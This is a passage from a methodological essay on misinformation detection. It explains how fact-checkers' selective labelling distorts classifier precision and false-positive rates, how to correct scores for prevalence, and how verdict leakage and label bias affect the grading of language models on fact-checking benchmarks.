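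Every kind of text must also have some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this condition often fails when people decide which cases get labels, because they never send the ones they find easy to be labelled. For example, nobody fact-checks an announcement that the council will meet on Tuesday, so a classifier has to extrapolate to such items from much more contentious ones.

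### If the ratio is constant

Suppose fact-checkers examine 20 per cent of all fakes and 2 per cent of all true items, whatever their subject or style. The checked items in each group would be typical of that group, so the classifier's recall and false-positive rate (the share of true items it wrongly flags) would stay the same in use.

Its precision would not. If π is the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

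precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

The table applies this to 10,000 items and a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10.

| Prevalence | Fakes flagged | True items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, roughly as in MuMiN | 8,550 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 50%, a balanced test | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 0.16 |

The classifier is 90 per cent accurate in every row. When 2 per cent of items are false, more than five-sixths of the items it flags as false are true.

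To reach a precision of 0.90 at that prevalence with the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent. Few datasets of verdicts could confirm such a low rate. MuMiN, for example, has fewer than 700 factual claims, so a classifier with that rate would produce only one or two false alarms on them.

When a test set contains mostly fake items, precision barely changes with the false-positive rate, so it is almost no help in estimating that rate. If the classifier in the table wrongly flagged half of all true items instead of a tenth, its precision would fall only from 0.99 to 0.97 at 95 per cent prevalence, but from 0.16 to 0.04 at 2 per cent.

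Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in financial data, where they could check every answer. Their program treated sudden movements in American stock-index futures as signs of an official economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates:

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
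| First Friday of each month, for jobs figures | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month, for inflation figures | 10.5% | 18% |

Averaging the program's results on the first two sets would have given an expected precision of 95.5 per cent on the third. The formula gave 17.7 per cent, very close to the measured 18.3. It came this close partly because Huang and colleagues used the recall from the third set. The false-positive rate was also about a third in both sets that contained dates without announcements, probably because random price movements are similar from day to day; true news stories vary much more.

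### Correcting the scores

A change in prevalence also affects individual scores. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, warn that a classifier's probabilities are not valid for real-world data if its training set had a different class balance. If the ratio is constant, a researcher can correct them without retraining:

new odds = old odds × (odds of fake in use) / (odds of fake in training).

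Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of fake and true items, so the odds that a training item is fake are 1. It gives a post a score of 0.80, which corresponds to odds of 0.80/0.20, or 4. If 2 per cent of the posts it classifies in use are fake, the odds that such a post is fake are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, before considering its score. Adjusting the score for this lower share gives odds of 4 × 0.0204 = 0.082, or a probability of about 0.08. A post would need an original score above 0.98 to be more likely fake than true.

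Even a high score can be evidence that a post is genuine. If 95 per cent of the training examples were fake, a score of 0.80 is below average, which means the text made the post less likely to be fake. At 2 per cent prevalence, the corrected probability that the post is fake is 0.4 per cent.

Leaving the scores uncorrected has the same effect as treating one kind of mistake as worse than the other by a particular factor. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to change the share of negative examples in a training set when some mistakes are worse than others, and Hein shows that selection by class is equivalent. If fact-checkers are ten times as likely to examine a fake story as a true one, an uncorrected classifier makes the right decisions for someone who thinks missing a fake is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

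The correction leaves the posts in the same order, from most to least suspicious, so it doesn't make the classifier any better at separating fake posts from true ones. It also assumes that the original scores were accurate probabilities for the training mix. The simple version, which compares prevalence in training and use, requires selection to depend only on whether an item is fake. If fact-checkers also preferred certain subjects, by the same factor for fake and true items, dividing by the selection ratio would still be correct, but the researcher could no longer calculate that ratio from the two prevalences. Recall and the false-positive rate might change too.

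### How common fakes are in what people see

To make the correction, a researcher needs the prevalence in use, which the archive can't supply. The most recent large estimate is in Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026). The fact-checking organisation and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. They drew 500 posts per platform and country at random, weighted so that a post with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers then judged each sampled post.

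The fact-checkers had to judge dull posts as well as suspicious ones, which avoids the usual selection by journalists. The last column of the table shows the precision, at each platform's prevalence, of a classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10.

| Platform | False or misleading posts (95% confidence interval) | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6 to 27.5) | 0.75 |
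| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2 to 16.8) | 0.61 |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6 to 13.9) | 0.56 |
| X | 10.6% (9.0 to 12.2) | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5 to 9.2) | 0.43 |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.08 |

Science Feedback measured these shares among posts it found by searching for the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, not among everything people see. It chose these topics partly because they attract misinformation. Half of the search terms were neutral, such as "migrants". The others were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam", and probably raised the figures. It also excluded entertainment, sport and other irrelevant posts from the calculation. If a fifth of TikTok views went to posts on the five topics and nothing else on the platform were fake, the overall prevalence would be 5 per cent and the precision 0.32.

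Measured prevalence also depends on what counts as fake. The percentages exclude "borderline" posts, which support a misleading narrative without necessarily stating a falsehood. With borderline and abusive posts included, TikTok's figure rises to 43 per cent. A researcher should therefore measure prevalence with the same mapping as the training labels. It is also worth remeasuring periodically because prevalence can change. TikTok's figure had been about 20 per cent in the spring of 2025.

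Subjects also differ. Health accounted for 43 per cent of the false or misleading posts and national politics for 12 per cent, so PolitiFact's political statements would have given a classifier little training on much of what Europeans saw.

### If the ratio varies

No single correction works if fact-checkers' choice of posts favours fakes more strongly in some subjects than in others. For example, people might publish 10,000 posts with dramatic photographs and 10,000 with economic statistics, and 10 per cent of each might be fake. Fact-checkers rarely check a photograph unless something looks wrong, but they check economic statistics more routinely.

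| | Photographs | Economic statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Fake posts published | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True posts published | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Fake posts checked | 100 (10%) | 40 (4%) |
| True posts checked | 90 (1%) | 180 (2%) |
| Selection ratio | 10 | 2 |
| Share fake among all posts | 10% | 10% |
| Share fake among checked posts | 53% | 18% |

In the checked set, a post with a photograph is almost three times as likely to be fake as one with statistics, but in the full set the two are equally likely to be fake. A classifier that learns the difference in the checked set has correctly learned a pattern in its training data, and this would raise its score in a test on other checked posts.

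Correcting for prevalence doesn't remove the pattern. Of the 410 checked posts, 140 (34 per cent) are fake. If the researcher knows that the real figure is 10 per cent and adjusts the scores accordingly, the classifier's estimate falls from 53 to 19 per cent for photographs and from 18 to 4.5 per cent for statistics, when both should be 10 per cent.

The researcher could fix this by applying each topic's own ratio, but that ratio can't be worked out from the checked posts. If 53 per cent of a topic's archived posts are fake, the share among all posts on that topic could be 10 per cent with a ratio of 10, 36 per cent with a ratio of 2, or 53 per cent with a ratio of 1. The training data would be identical in all three cases. Hein states the general result that training data alone give no information about the probability of selection for each text and class. The large differences between topics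 in PolitiFact's and Snopes' archives, such as the low share of true verdicts on the coronavirus, could have the same range of explanations.

The same problem arises in other fields when one person's decision determines which outcomes become known. A bank finds out whether people repay a loan only if it lends them the money. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that such decisions can depend on both recorded features and unrecorded ones that are related to the outcome. Adjusting for both would remove the bias, but the unrecorded features aren't available to adjust for. In fact-checking, an unrecorded feature could be a journalist's phone call with the speaker.

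*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only if the recorded features account for selection and every kind of case has some chance of being selected. If the decision-maker knew more than those features record, as a judge may know more about a defendant than an algorithm does, the paper can only narrow down the possible answers. A researcher could do something similar with fact-checks. If the ratio for photographs is between 2 and 10, between 10 and 36 per cent of them are fake. That range is wide, and the limits of 2 and 10 would have to come from evidence outside the archive.

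Selection makes only some decisions wrong. Suppose a classifier has learned the exact probabilities in the checked set and flags everything above 0.50. An item is more likely fake than true in the full set only if its odds of being fake among checked items are greater than the selection ratio. With a ratio of 10, this requires a score above 10/11, or 0.91. The classifier is therefore wrong to flag items that score between 0.50 and 0.91, but right to flag those above 0.91 and to pass those below 0.50. With a ratio of 2, it is wrong only about items between 0.50 and 0.67.

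The damage depends on how many items fall into that range. An obvious hoax may score so high that selection does not matter. Short political statements like those in LIAR are harder to classify, so accurate scores for many of them would be near the middle.

### True claims that sounded doubtful

The selection ratio can also vary with how surprising a claim sounds. A true statement usually enters PolitiFact's archive because somebody doubted it. PolitiFact might check a senator's claim that a town has more cows than voters and find it accurate, but nobody would check a report that the central bank had left interest rates unchanged. The false-positive rate on checked statements therefore measures how a classifier treats surprising truths, and the rate for ordinary news could be much lower or much higher.

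Suppose that 80 per cent of the true items in a test set sound doubtful, compared with 5 per cent of true items in use. Two classifiers have the same recall of 0.90 and the same false-positive rate in the test:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among doubtful-sounding true items | 12% | 5% |
| Flags among ordinary true items | 2% | 30% |
| False-positive rate in the test | 10% | 10% |
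| False-positive rate in use | 2.5% | 29% |
| Precision in use, if 2% of items are fake | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Classifier A labels ordinary news accurately because little in it resembles a hoax. Classifier B was trained on so little ordinary news that it often labels unfamiliar material as fake. Their test scores are the same, so the precision formula would predict 0.16 for both. The formula is correct, but the false-positive rate used in it was measured on true items that fact-checkers had selected rather than on ordinary news.

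Selection can also change recall, because fact-checkers prefer clearly worded claims and a classifier trained on their verdicts may miss vaguer falsehoods. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of images and other media used in misinformation, relies on fact-checks and states that its results may not match misinformation as a whole. It still treats fact-checks as a reasonable sample, at least somewhat in proportion to the impact or harm of the claims. This may well be fair for widely shared fakes, but it gives no reason to expect the true claims in an archive to resemble ordinary news.

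### A test on comments from before the pandemic

Few studies have compared a classifier's results on a labelled dataset with its results on unselected material, because someone would have to label that material too. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023), in *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, avoided most of this labelling by using comments written before COVID-19 appeared. Those comments cannot contain misinformation about the disease, so any that a classifier flags as COVID-19 misinformation are false positives.

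Researchers trained versions of BERT on published datasets of COVID-19 misinformation. They then ran the models on a million random YouTube comments from before 12 December 2019, taken from the channels of CNN, Fox News, MSNBC and One America News Network.

| Training data | F1 for misinformation in the dataset's own test | Earlier comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Infodemic (tweets) | 0.79 | 1.7% |
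| MisCov19 (tweets) | 0.69 | 7.6% |
| COVID-19 Rumor (news and tweets) | 0.90 | 18.3% |
| CoAID (news) | 0.91 | 62.2% |

The two classifiers with the highest test scores raised the most false alarms. The CoAID classifier had an F1 of 0.97 for items that were not misinformation, so it must have wrongly flagged only a few per cent of them in its own test. On the comments, that rate rose to 62 per cent. The test rate would have carried over if the dataset's negative examples had been typical of ordinary material, and no correction for prevalence would have predicted the rise.

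Selection by fact-checkers can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier was also applied to a different kind of writing. CoAID's texts average only 11 words and come from news media. Wrongly flagged comments were free of misinformation about COVID-19, but not necessarily accurate.

Yoo and KhudaBukhsh also labelled a random sample of 5,000 comments from after the outbreak and found that about 1.7 per cent were COVID-19 misinformation. A classifier trained on five datasets together flagged 13.6 per cent of a million comments from the same period. Even if it caught all the misinformation, only about one in eight of its flags could have been correct. One of the comments it ranked as most suspicious accused Ohio State University of giving American students' places to Chinese students. The classifier may have learned to associate hostile remarks about China with misinformation about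 the virus.

Much of the problem seems to have been a lack of ordinary examples. Adding 1,000 random comments from after the outbreak to the training data, all labelled as not misinformation, cut the share of later comments that the classifier flagged from 13.6 to 4.0 per cent. About 17 of the added labels were probably wrong, but they evidently did little harm. Even after the drop, at most about four in ten of the remaining flags could have been correct.

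## Using verdicts to grade language models

Since about 2023, many researchers have stopped training classifiers. Instead, they ask a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, whether a claim is true and compare its answer with the fact-checker's verdict. The prompt may contain only the claim or some evidence as well, and some models search the web before answering. The verdicts are now used to grade the model rather than to train it. A wrong verdict therefore no longer affects training, but it still lowers the score of a model that answers correctly.

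*A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2023), an early comparison, used an OpenAI model to score 22,337 PolitiFact statements for truthfulness from 0 to 100. If scores of 50 or more count as true, the model rated about 15,000 statements true, while PolitiFact rated about 7,000 true. Li and colleagues presented the model as a less subjective second opinion, but it may have lacked the relevant facts. PolitiFact rated 72 per cent of the statements made after the model's training data ended in June 2021 False or Pants on Fire. The model still gave 53 per cent of these later statements a score of 80 or more, only slightly below the 58 per cent for earlier statements.

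In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 6,137 PolitiFact statements. The models could answer with any of the six ratings or "not enough information". Without web search, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's rating 27 per cent of the time, less than the 31 per cent that always answering False would have scored. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, matched the rating 42 per cent of the time.

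Newer models still do poorly on mixed claims. *OpenFC* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on claims labelled supported, refuted or conflicting. Without search, GPT-5.4 was 44 per cent accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 49 per cent accurate. Search tools raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 65 per cent, but it labelled only 9 per cent of the conflicting claims correctly, up from 1 per cent without search. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the best systems would probably score higher now.

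### Scoring "uncertain"

Unlike a trained classifier, which has to choose a class, a language model can decline to answer. Saju and colleagues asked five models to label their 61,514 multilingual claims true or false, or to answer "no verdict". GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, but it answered only 57 per cent of the claims, so the calculation must have excluded those it declined. The last column of the table counts every "no verdict" as a failure.

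| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it answered | Correct answers as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17% | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 34% |

GPT-4o drops from first place to third. The column that matters depends on what happens to the unanswered claims. A newsroom that passes them to a journalist may prefer GPT-4o, while a company that needs a label for every post may not. A paper should therefore report both the share of claims a model answered and its accuracy on those claims.

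Declining to answer is useful only if the model is more accurate on the claims it does answer. TRUST Agents, the evidence-seeking system that Gaddam and colleagues tested on LIAR, seems to fail this test. With about 82 per cent of its answers "uncertain", the elaborate version was 49.5 per cent accurate when those answers counted as false and 52.0 per cent when they counted as true. Adding the two scores counts each uncertain statement as correct once and each correct answer twice. If *c* is the share of all statements that the system answered correctly, then

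49.5 + 52.0 = 2*c* + 82,

so *c* is about 10 per cent. The system answered only 18 per cent of the statements, so it was right on about 54 per cent of those. The same calculation gives about 51 per cent for the basic version. A BERT model trained on LIAR answered every statement and was 65 per cent accurate, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model working without the agents, reached 58 per cent. Gaddam and colleagues attribute the many uncertain answers partly to a limited evidence collection, mostly Wikipedia and selected trusted documents.

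DeVerna and colleagues saw the opposite problem. When the fact-check summaries they supplied did not include the relevant one, models often chose a rating anyway instead of answering "not enough information".

### Exact ratings and two classes

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested how much a prompt's wording affects a model's ratings. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B each rated 1,200 PolitiFact statements, 200 from each of the six ratings, using 20 prompts that asked the same question in different words. The models matched PolitiFact's exact rating about 30 per cent of the time. Liu also scored closeness as 1 − *d*/5, where *d* is the number of steps between the model's rating and PolitiFact's. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.763, and its averages for individual prompts ranged only from 0.755 to 0.770.

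Always answering Half True would score a closeness of 0.70 on this sample if the ratings are evenly spaced, so a closeness of 0.763 is less impressive than it looks beside 30 per cent accuracy. Llama's average was 0.709, barely above what that strategy would score.

Individual labels also changed between prompts, even though the averages stayed steady. Depending on the pair of prompts compared, a model gave between 46 and 71 per cent of the statements the same rating under both. Liu's description of the models as stubbornly consistent fits their average scores, but a researcher who needed a label for each statement could get a different one for about half of them by rephrasing the question.

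Exact accuracy and two-class accuracy can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose two systems rate 600 statements, 100 from each rating, and Half True counts as true. System A finds PolitiFact's article for half of the statements and copies the rating, and guesses at random on the rest. System B researches each statement and usually gets the facts right, but can't reliably tell neighbouring PolitiFact ratings apart.

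| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rating | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong rating, right class | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong class | 150 | 90 |
| Six-way accuracy | 58% | 35% |
| Two-class accuracy | 75% | 85% |

System A scores much higher on six-way accuracy, even though System B would be better for a claim that hasn't been fact-checked. Copying an exact rating is much easier than working it out from the facts, so this measure is especially sensitive to leaks of the published verdict.

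Some of the difference between neighbouring ratings is unrelated to accuracy. Even the best system in DeVerna and colleagues' study, which had web search and summaries of PolitiFact's articles, identified only 64 per cent of Pants on Fire statements. It probably rated most of the others False, since its precision for False was noticeably lower than for the other ratings. A two-class score would count those answers as correct.

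### Two ways the verdict can leak

A model with web search may find the fact-check it is being graded against. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 27 to 77 per cent, and 46 per cent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the statement it was rating. It may have read the article in other cases without citing it.

DeVerna and colleagues also gave GPT-4o summaries of PolitiFact's articles, each of which ended with the verdict. Accuracy rose to 86 per cent without search and 92 per cent with it. They conclude that models need carefully chosen evidence. This is a good result for a tool that recognises claims fact-checkers have already examined, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would judge a new claim.

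The other leak is through training, since a model may have read the fact-check, or later news that settled the question, before anyone tested it. To look for this, Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, first asked Qwen3-14B to judge without evidence 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with human labels and web evidence. They then replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders and asked again.

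Qwen's accuracy fell only from 71 to 68 per cent, the score a program would get by rejecting every claim. But the share of true claims that Qwen accepted fell from 42 to 13 per cent. GPT-2 XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before almost all of the claims, accepted more true claims after the change. The contrast suggests that Qwen had been recalling events rather than judging the wording.

But the masking was crude. The software misclassified COVID-19 as a person, so "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim about a vaccine to fight somebody. The probability Qwen assigned to the claim being true fell from 1 to 0, perhaps partly because the new sentence made no sense. GPT-2 XL is also an imperfect comparison because it is a much weaker model.

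### Testing only newer claims

Researchers can reduce leakage from training by testing a model on claims that appeared after its training data ended. *VeriTaS* adds claims every quarter for this purpose and reports that scores on older claims substantially overstate how well models would do in practice.

Saju and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o was more accurate on claims from after its official cut-off (80 per cent) than on earlier ones (73 per cent). They suggest that OpenAI may have added later data, or that the models relied on how claims were phrased. A change in the mix of verdicts could also explain the difference. If verdicts became more negative across this collection, as PolitiFact's did between LIAR and LIAR-New, a model inclined to answer "false" would score higher on the later claims without any new knowledge. Separate accuracy figures for true and false claims would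 help to settle the question.

Old facts may also be enough to check a recent claim. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) compared fact-checks written by language models with the published ones and found suspiciously close matches even for articles published after the models' cut-offs. Some of the claims concerned historical events or established policies. A human fact-checker would use the same background knowledge, so relying on it is not necessarily cheating.

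Another option is to use models older than the dataset. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B because both predate the EuroVerdict dataset, which came out in July 2025. Their training data therefore excludes the finished dataset but could still include any of its fact-checks that were already online. This approach also limits the test to models that are now well behind the best.

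### Restricting the evidence

Researchers can keep a search from returning the verdict by blocking fact-checkers' websites and excluding pages published after the claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the QuanTemp++ dataset, blocked more than 150 fact-checking domains and used the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages.

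Date filters are unreliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were now known. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the cut-off date, and for 41 per cent, at least one page gave the answer outright. Publishers update old pages, and old articles may link to newer headlines. Copies of pages saved before the claim was made would be safer.

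After excluding fact-checking sites from AVeriTeC's evidence, Lu and Setiawan also removed every page they could not date to on or before the day of the claim. Qwen3-14B's two-class accuracy fell from 84.4 to 78.2 per cent. It scored 75.3 per cent with no evidence, so the remaining pages added only about three points.

The fall in accuracy overstates the effect of hindsight, because many pages had no usable date and the restriction left the model with no evidence for 54 per cent of the claims. Where some early evidence remained, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, from 85.5 to 82.4 per cent.

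On QuanTemp++, the same restriction made almost no difference, since only about 4 per cent of the evidence seemed to be newer than the claim. Lu and Setiawan dated most of the evidence from web addresses and search results, which would not show later edits to a page.

### Removing the fact-checker's conclusions

Some tests give the model the fact-checker's article as evidence, and the article usually states the conclusion. In *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) had annotators remove sentences that gave away the conclusion from 2,982 PolitiFact articles. One article was about a photograph that supposedly showed a crash in Eminence, Indiana. The annotators deleted the remark that people were mischaracterising an old picture, but kept the fact that a photographer had taken it in Fort Worth, Texas, a year earlier.

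The deletions shortened the articles by 18 per cent on average. Articles about false claims lost 25 per cent of their text and those about true claims lost 10 per cent, so conclusions and commentary made up a larger share of the debunkings. The table shows how the models' macro-F1 changed on five ratings, with Pants on Fire merged into False.

| System | Full article | Conclusions removed |
|---|---|---|
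| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Recon, Answer, Verify with Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Gemma had the highest score with the full article and the lowest without the conclusions. It was apparently good at finding the verdict in the text, which is a different skill from assessing evidence.

Shukla and colleagues designed the last system in the table, in which one agent asks a question about the claim, another answers it from the article, and the first decides whether to ask more. A third agent then uses the questions and answers to choose a rating. The smaller fall suggests that this questioning helps, although the system also used a much larger model. When it answered the questions from memory instead of the article, it scored only 0.26.

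Even the edited articles are more helpful than the evidence available for a new claim, because a PolitiFact journalist had already found the relevant facts and left out the irrelevant ones. But the annotators removed some of the reasoning that connected the facts, so part of the fall may have occurred because legitimate explanation was lost.

### When the model and the verdict disagree

A disagreement counts against the model in any of these tests, but it can have at least four causes.

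| Cause | What a reviewer would find | How to treat the item |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | It misread the claim or relied on a bad source | Count it as an error |
| The thresholds differ | The model and the fact-checker agree on the facts but choose neighbouring ratings | Report it separately from factual errors |
| There is new evidence | The decisive source appeared after the fact-check | Judge the model by what people knew at the time, or remove the item |
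| The verdict is wrong | Evidence available at the time contradicts it | Have a second person check it, then correct the label |

Suppose PolitiFact rated a claim about a governor's tax record Mostly False, and a model rates it False. If both cite the same budget figures, they probably set the threshold between the two ratings differently. If the model cites a revised budget published a year later, PolitiFact's rating may have been right at the time. The reviewer should open the sources rather than rely on the model's explanation, which may not describe how it reached its answer.

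The review of disputed NewsBench labels showed that some of them were wrong. Wrong verdicts are harder to find when they have leaked to a model, because a model that copies the published ratings will agree with the wrong ones too.

Using a second model as the referee is cheaper but risky, because two models, like two fact-checkers, can agree on a mistake. *Fact-check?* (2026) studied Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Perplexity, an AI search service, agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones, excluding claims that Perplexity could not resolve or judged to be mixed. An earlier study by Renault and colleagues found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on only 57.9 per cent of posts. The studies used different posts and categories, so the figures are not directly comparable.

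### Which label biases remain

Which claims fact-checkers choose to check still affects the score. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on 2,159 PolitiFact claims, of which 1,958 were False or Mostly False. The model identified 92 per cent of these but only 52 per cent of the True and Mostly True claims. Its overall accuracy was about 89 per cent, slightly worse than if it had called every claim false. With equal numbers of true and false claims, it would have scored about 72 per cent.

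A model can score higher on a test with no true claims simply by calling more claims false. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) gave GPT-5 false scientific claims together with the studies they cited. More detailed fact-checking instructions raised the share it called incorrect from 33 to 75 per cent. The instructions may well have helped GPT-5 detect that the studies didn't support the claims, but they may also have made it reject accurate claims, which this dataset could not test.

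How verdicts are mapped to two classes also still matters. In *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026) had several OpenAI models label 1,165 PolitiFact claims as misinformation or not. They then compared the same answers with the verdicts, moving the dividing line up the six-point scale. For every model, the correlation with the verdicts was highest when Half True counted as misinformation, whereas most work on LIAR counts it as true. The models seem to have applied a stricter standard than the usual mapping, so part of their apparent error came from where the researcher put the dividing line.

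Shortcuts learned in training matter less here, because a model cannot pick up quirks from labels it never trained on. It may still judge claims partly by tone, as Saju and colleagues suspect.

Researchers can reintroduce some of this bias when they choose a prompt. Shukla and colleagues tried seven prompts on held-back PolitiFact claims, and the F1 of one Llama model ranged from 0.29 to 0.52. Choosing the prompt that agrees best with PolitiFact is a mild form of training on its verdicts. The chosen prompt may suit PolitiFact's mix of claims and its thresholds but work less well on material that fact-checkers did not select.

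## Testing a classifier for label bias and correcting it

Test labels usually contain the same errors as training labels, so researchers need other tests to find those errors. The table lists these tests roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Train a simple model on common words or dates alone | It predicts the labels well |
| Read a sample of the texts without any evidence | Nobody could tell whether they are true |
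| Hold back whole outlets, periods and events | The score falls sharply |
| Test on another fact-checker's verdicts | The classifier gives almost everything the same label |
| Repeat the test under another mapping | The better of two classifiers becomes the worse one |
| Compare false-positive rates between groups | The classifier flags one group's accurate articles more often |
| Label a random sample of unchecked material | The false-positive rate is higher than in the original test |

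### Tests on the dataset itself

*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* comes with software for several of the quick tests, including the keyword test, which uses only a dataset's 40 most frequent words. Reading the most predictive of these words usually reveals what is wrong with the dataset. In TruthSeeker2023, "vaccines" and "michigan" were consistently associated with the label "false", and "wealth" and "marijuana" with the label "true". None of these words would reliably indicate truth or falsehood in another dataset.

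ISOT failed the date test badly, as Twitter15 and Twitter16 did. Researchers can't run this test on most datasets, because they don't include dates.

For the third test, eight experts read 1,230 claims from 29 datasets and judged whether anyone could assess them. They agreed that at least half were impossible to assess without a web search. LIAR and LIAR-New both passed the keyword test, but more than a quarter of their claims were too vague to assess even with a search. A classifier that does well on such claims from the text alone must be relying on something other than the facts.

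The guide also recommends reading at least 25 correct and 25 incorrect predictions. Two experts read 100 of GPT-4's answers on LIAR-New that disagreed with the label. Both judged the reasoning valid in 55 and invalid in 30. In one case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came with a fake video, which the statement did not mention. A sample of 25 reliably reveals only common problems, since finding no errors in 25 examples is still compatible with an error rate of up to 12 per cent.

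### Holding back outlets, dates and events

Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, tested five published classifiers on the usual random split and on two harder splits, one with outlets missing from the training data and one with articles published after a cut-off date. They reported the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random fake article as more suspicious than a random true one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

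A classifier based mainly on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.97 on a random split of NELA articles and 0.72 on unseen outlets. Bozarth and Budak had already deleted news sites' names from the text, so they suspect the classifier learned outlets' style conventions, such as the New York Times' use of "Mr." for the president. A classifier based on style and emotional tone was less affected. On a different collection, its AUC was 0.80 on a random split, 0.73 on unseen outlets and 0.82 on later articles. Zhou and colleagues found a similar fall on unseen sites with RoBERTa.

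A classifier can score worse on later articles for reasons other than being out of date. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) trained BERT on NELA articles from 2019. Its macro-F1 was 0.79 on other articles from that collection and 0.61 on the 2020 collection. Ageing may explain some of the drop, but the 2020 collection also drew on twice as many outlets, and the share of fakes rose from 22 to 52 per cent. A fairer test of ageing would keep the outlets and the class balance the same.

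Splitting by event means putting everything about one rumour in either the training set or the test set. If a dataset contains 500 posts that repeat one false claim, a random split might put 400 in the training set and 100 in the test set. The classifier could then label those 100 correctly just by recognising the rumour.

Bozarth and Budak also tested classifiers on articles from the days after major events in the 2016 American election campaign. Only one did much worse, a classifier that used no text and relied on which users had shared an article. Its false-positive rate was 10 points higher after scandals than after randomly chosen dates, possibly because people changed what they shared.

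### Testing on another fact-checker or dataset

Training a classifier on PolitiFact and testing it on Snopes would show whether it has learned one newsroom's habits, as long as both sets cover similar topics. Published tests usually change several things at once. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on three datasets and tested each version on all three. "Kaggle" is a set of news articles from a 2018 competition, and the figures are macro-F1 scores.

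| Trained on | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |

The version trained on ISOT was almost perfect on ISOT's own data but failed on the other datasets. On Kaggle, its accuracy was 54.8 per cent and its average F1, shown in the table, was 0.354. A program that gave every article the same label and had the same accuracy would get exactly that score, because its F1 would be 0.708 for that label and 0 for the other. On FakeNewsNet, where most articles are true, the classifier's accuracy was only 28.5 per cent, so it probably labelled nearly everything fake. It seems to have learned that anything unlike Reuters, the source of ISOT's true articles, is fake.

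The mapping from verdicts to labels can also cause a low score on another fact-checker's verdicts, so the researcher should repeat the test under each defensible mapping. If classifier A beats classifier B under one mapping and loses under another, neither is simply better at detecting fake news. The choice of measure can also change the ranking, as it did for one of Bozarth and Budak's classifiers, which came second by AUC and fourth by F1 in the same test.

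### Who gets the false alarms

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Bozarth and Budak looked for such differences among articles from 1,390 news sites that people had shared on Twitter around the 2016 election. They used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to decide which sites were credible.

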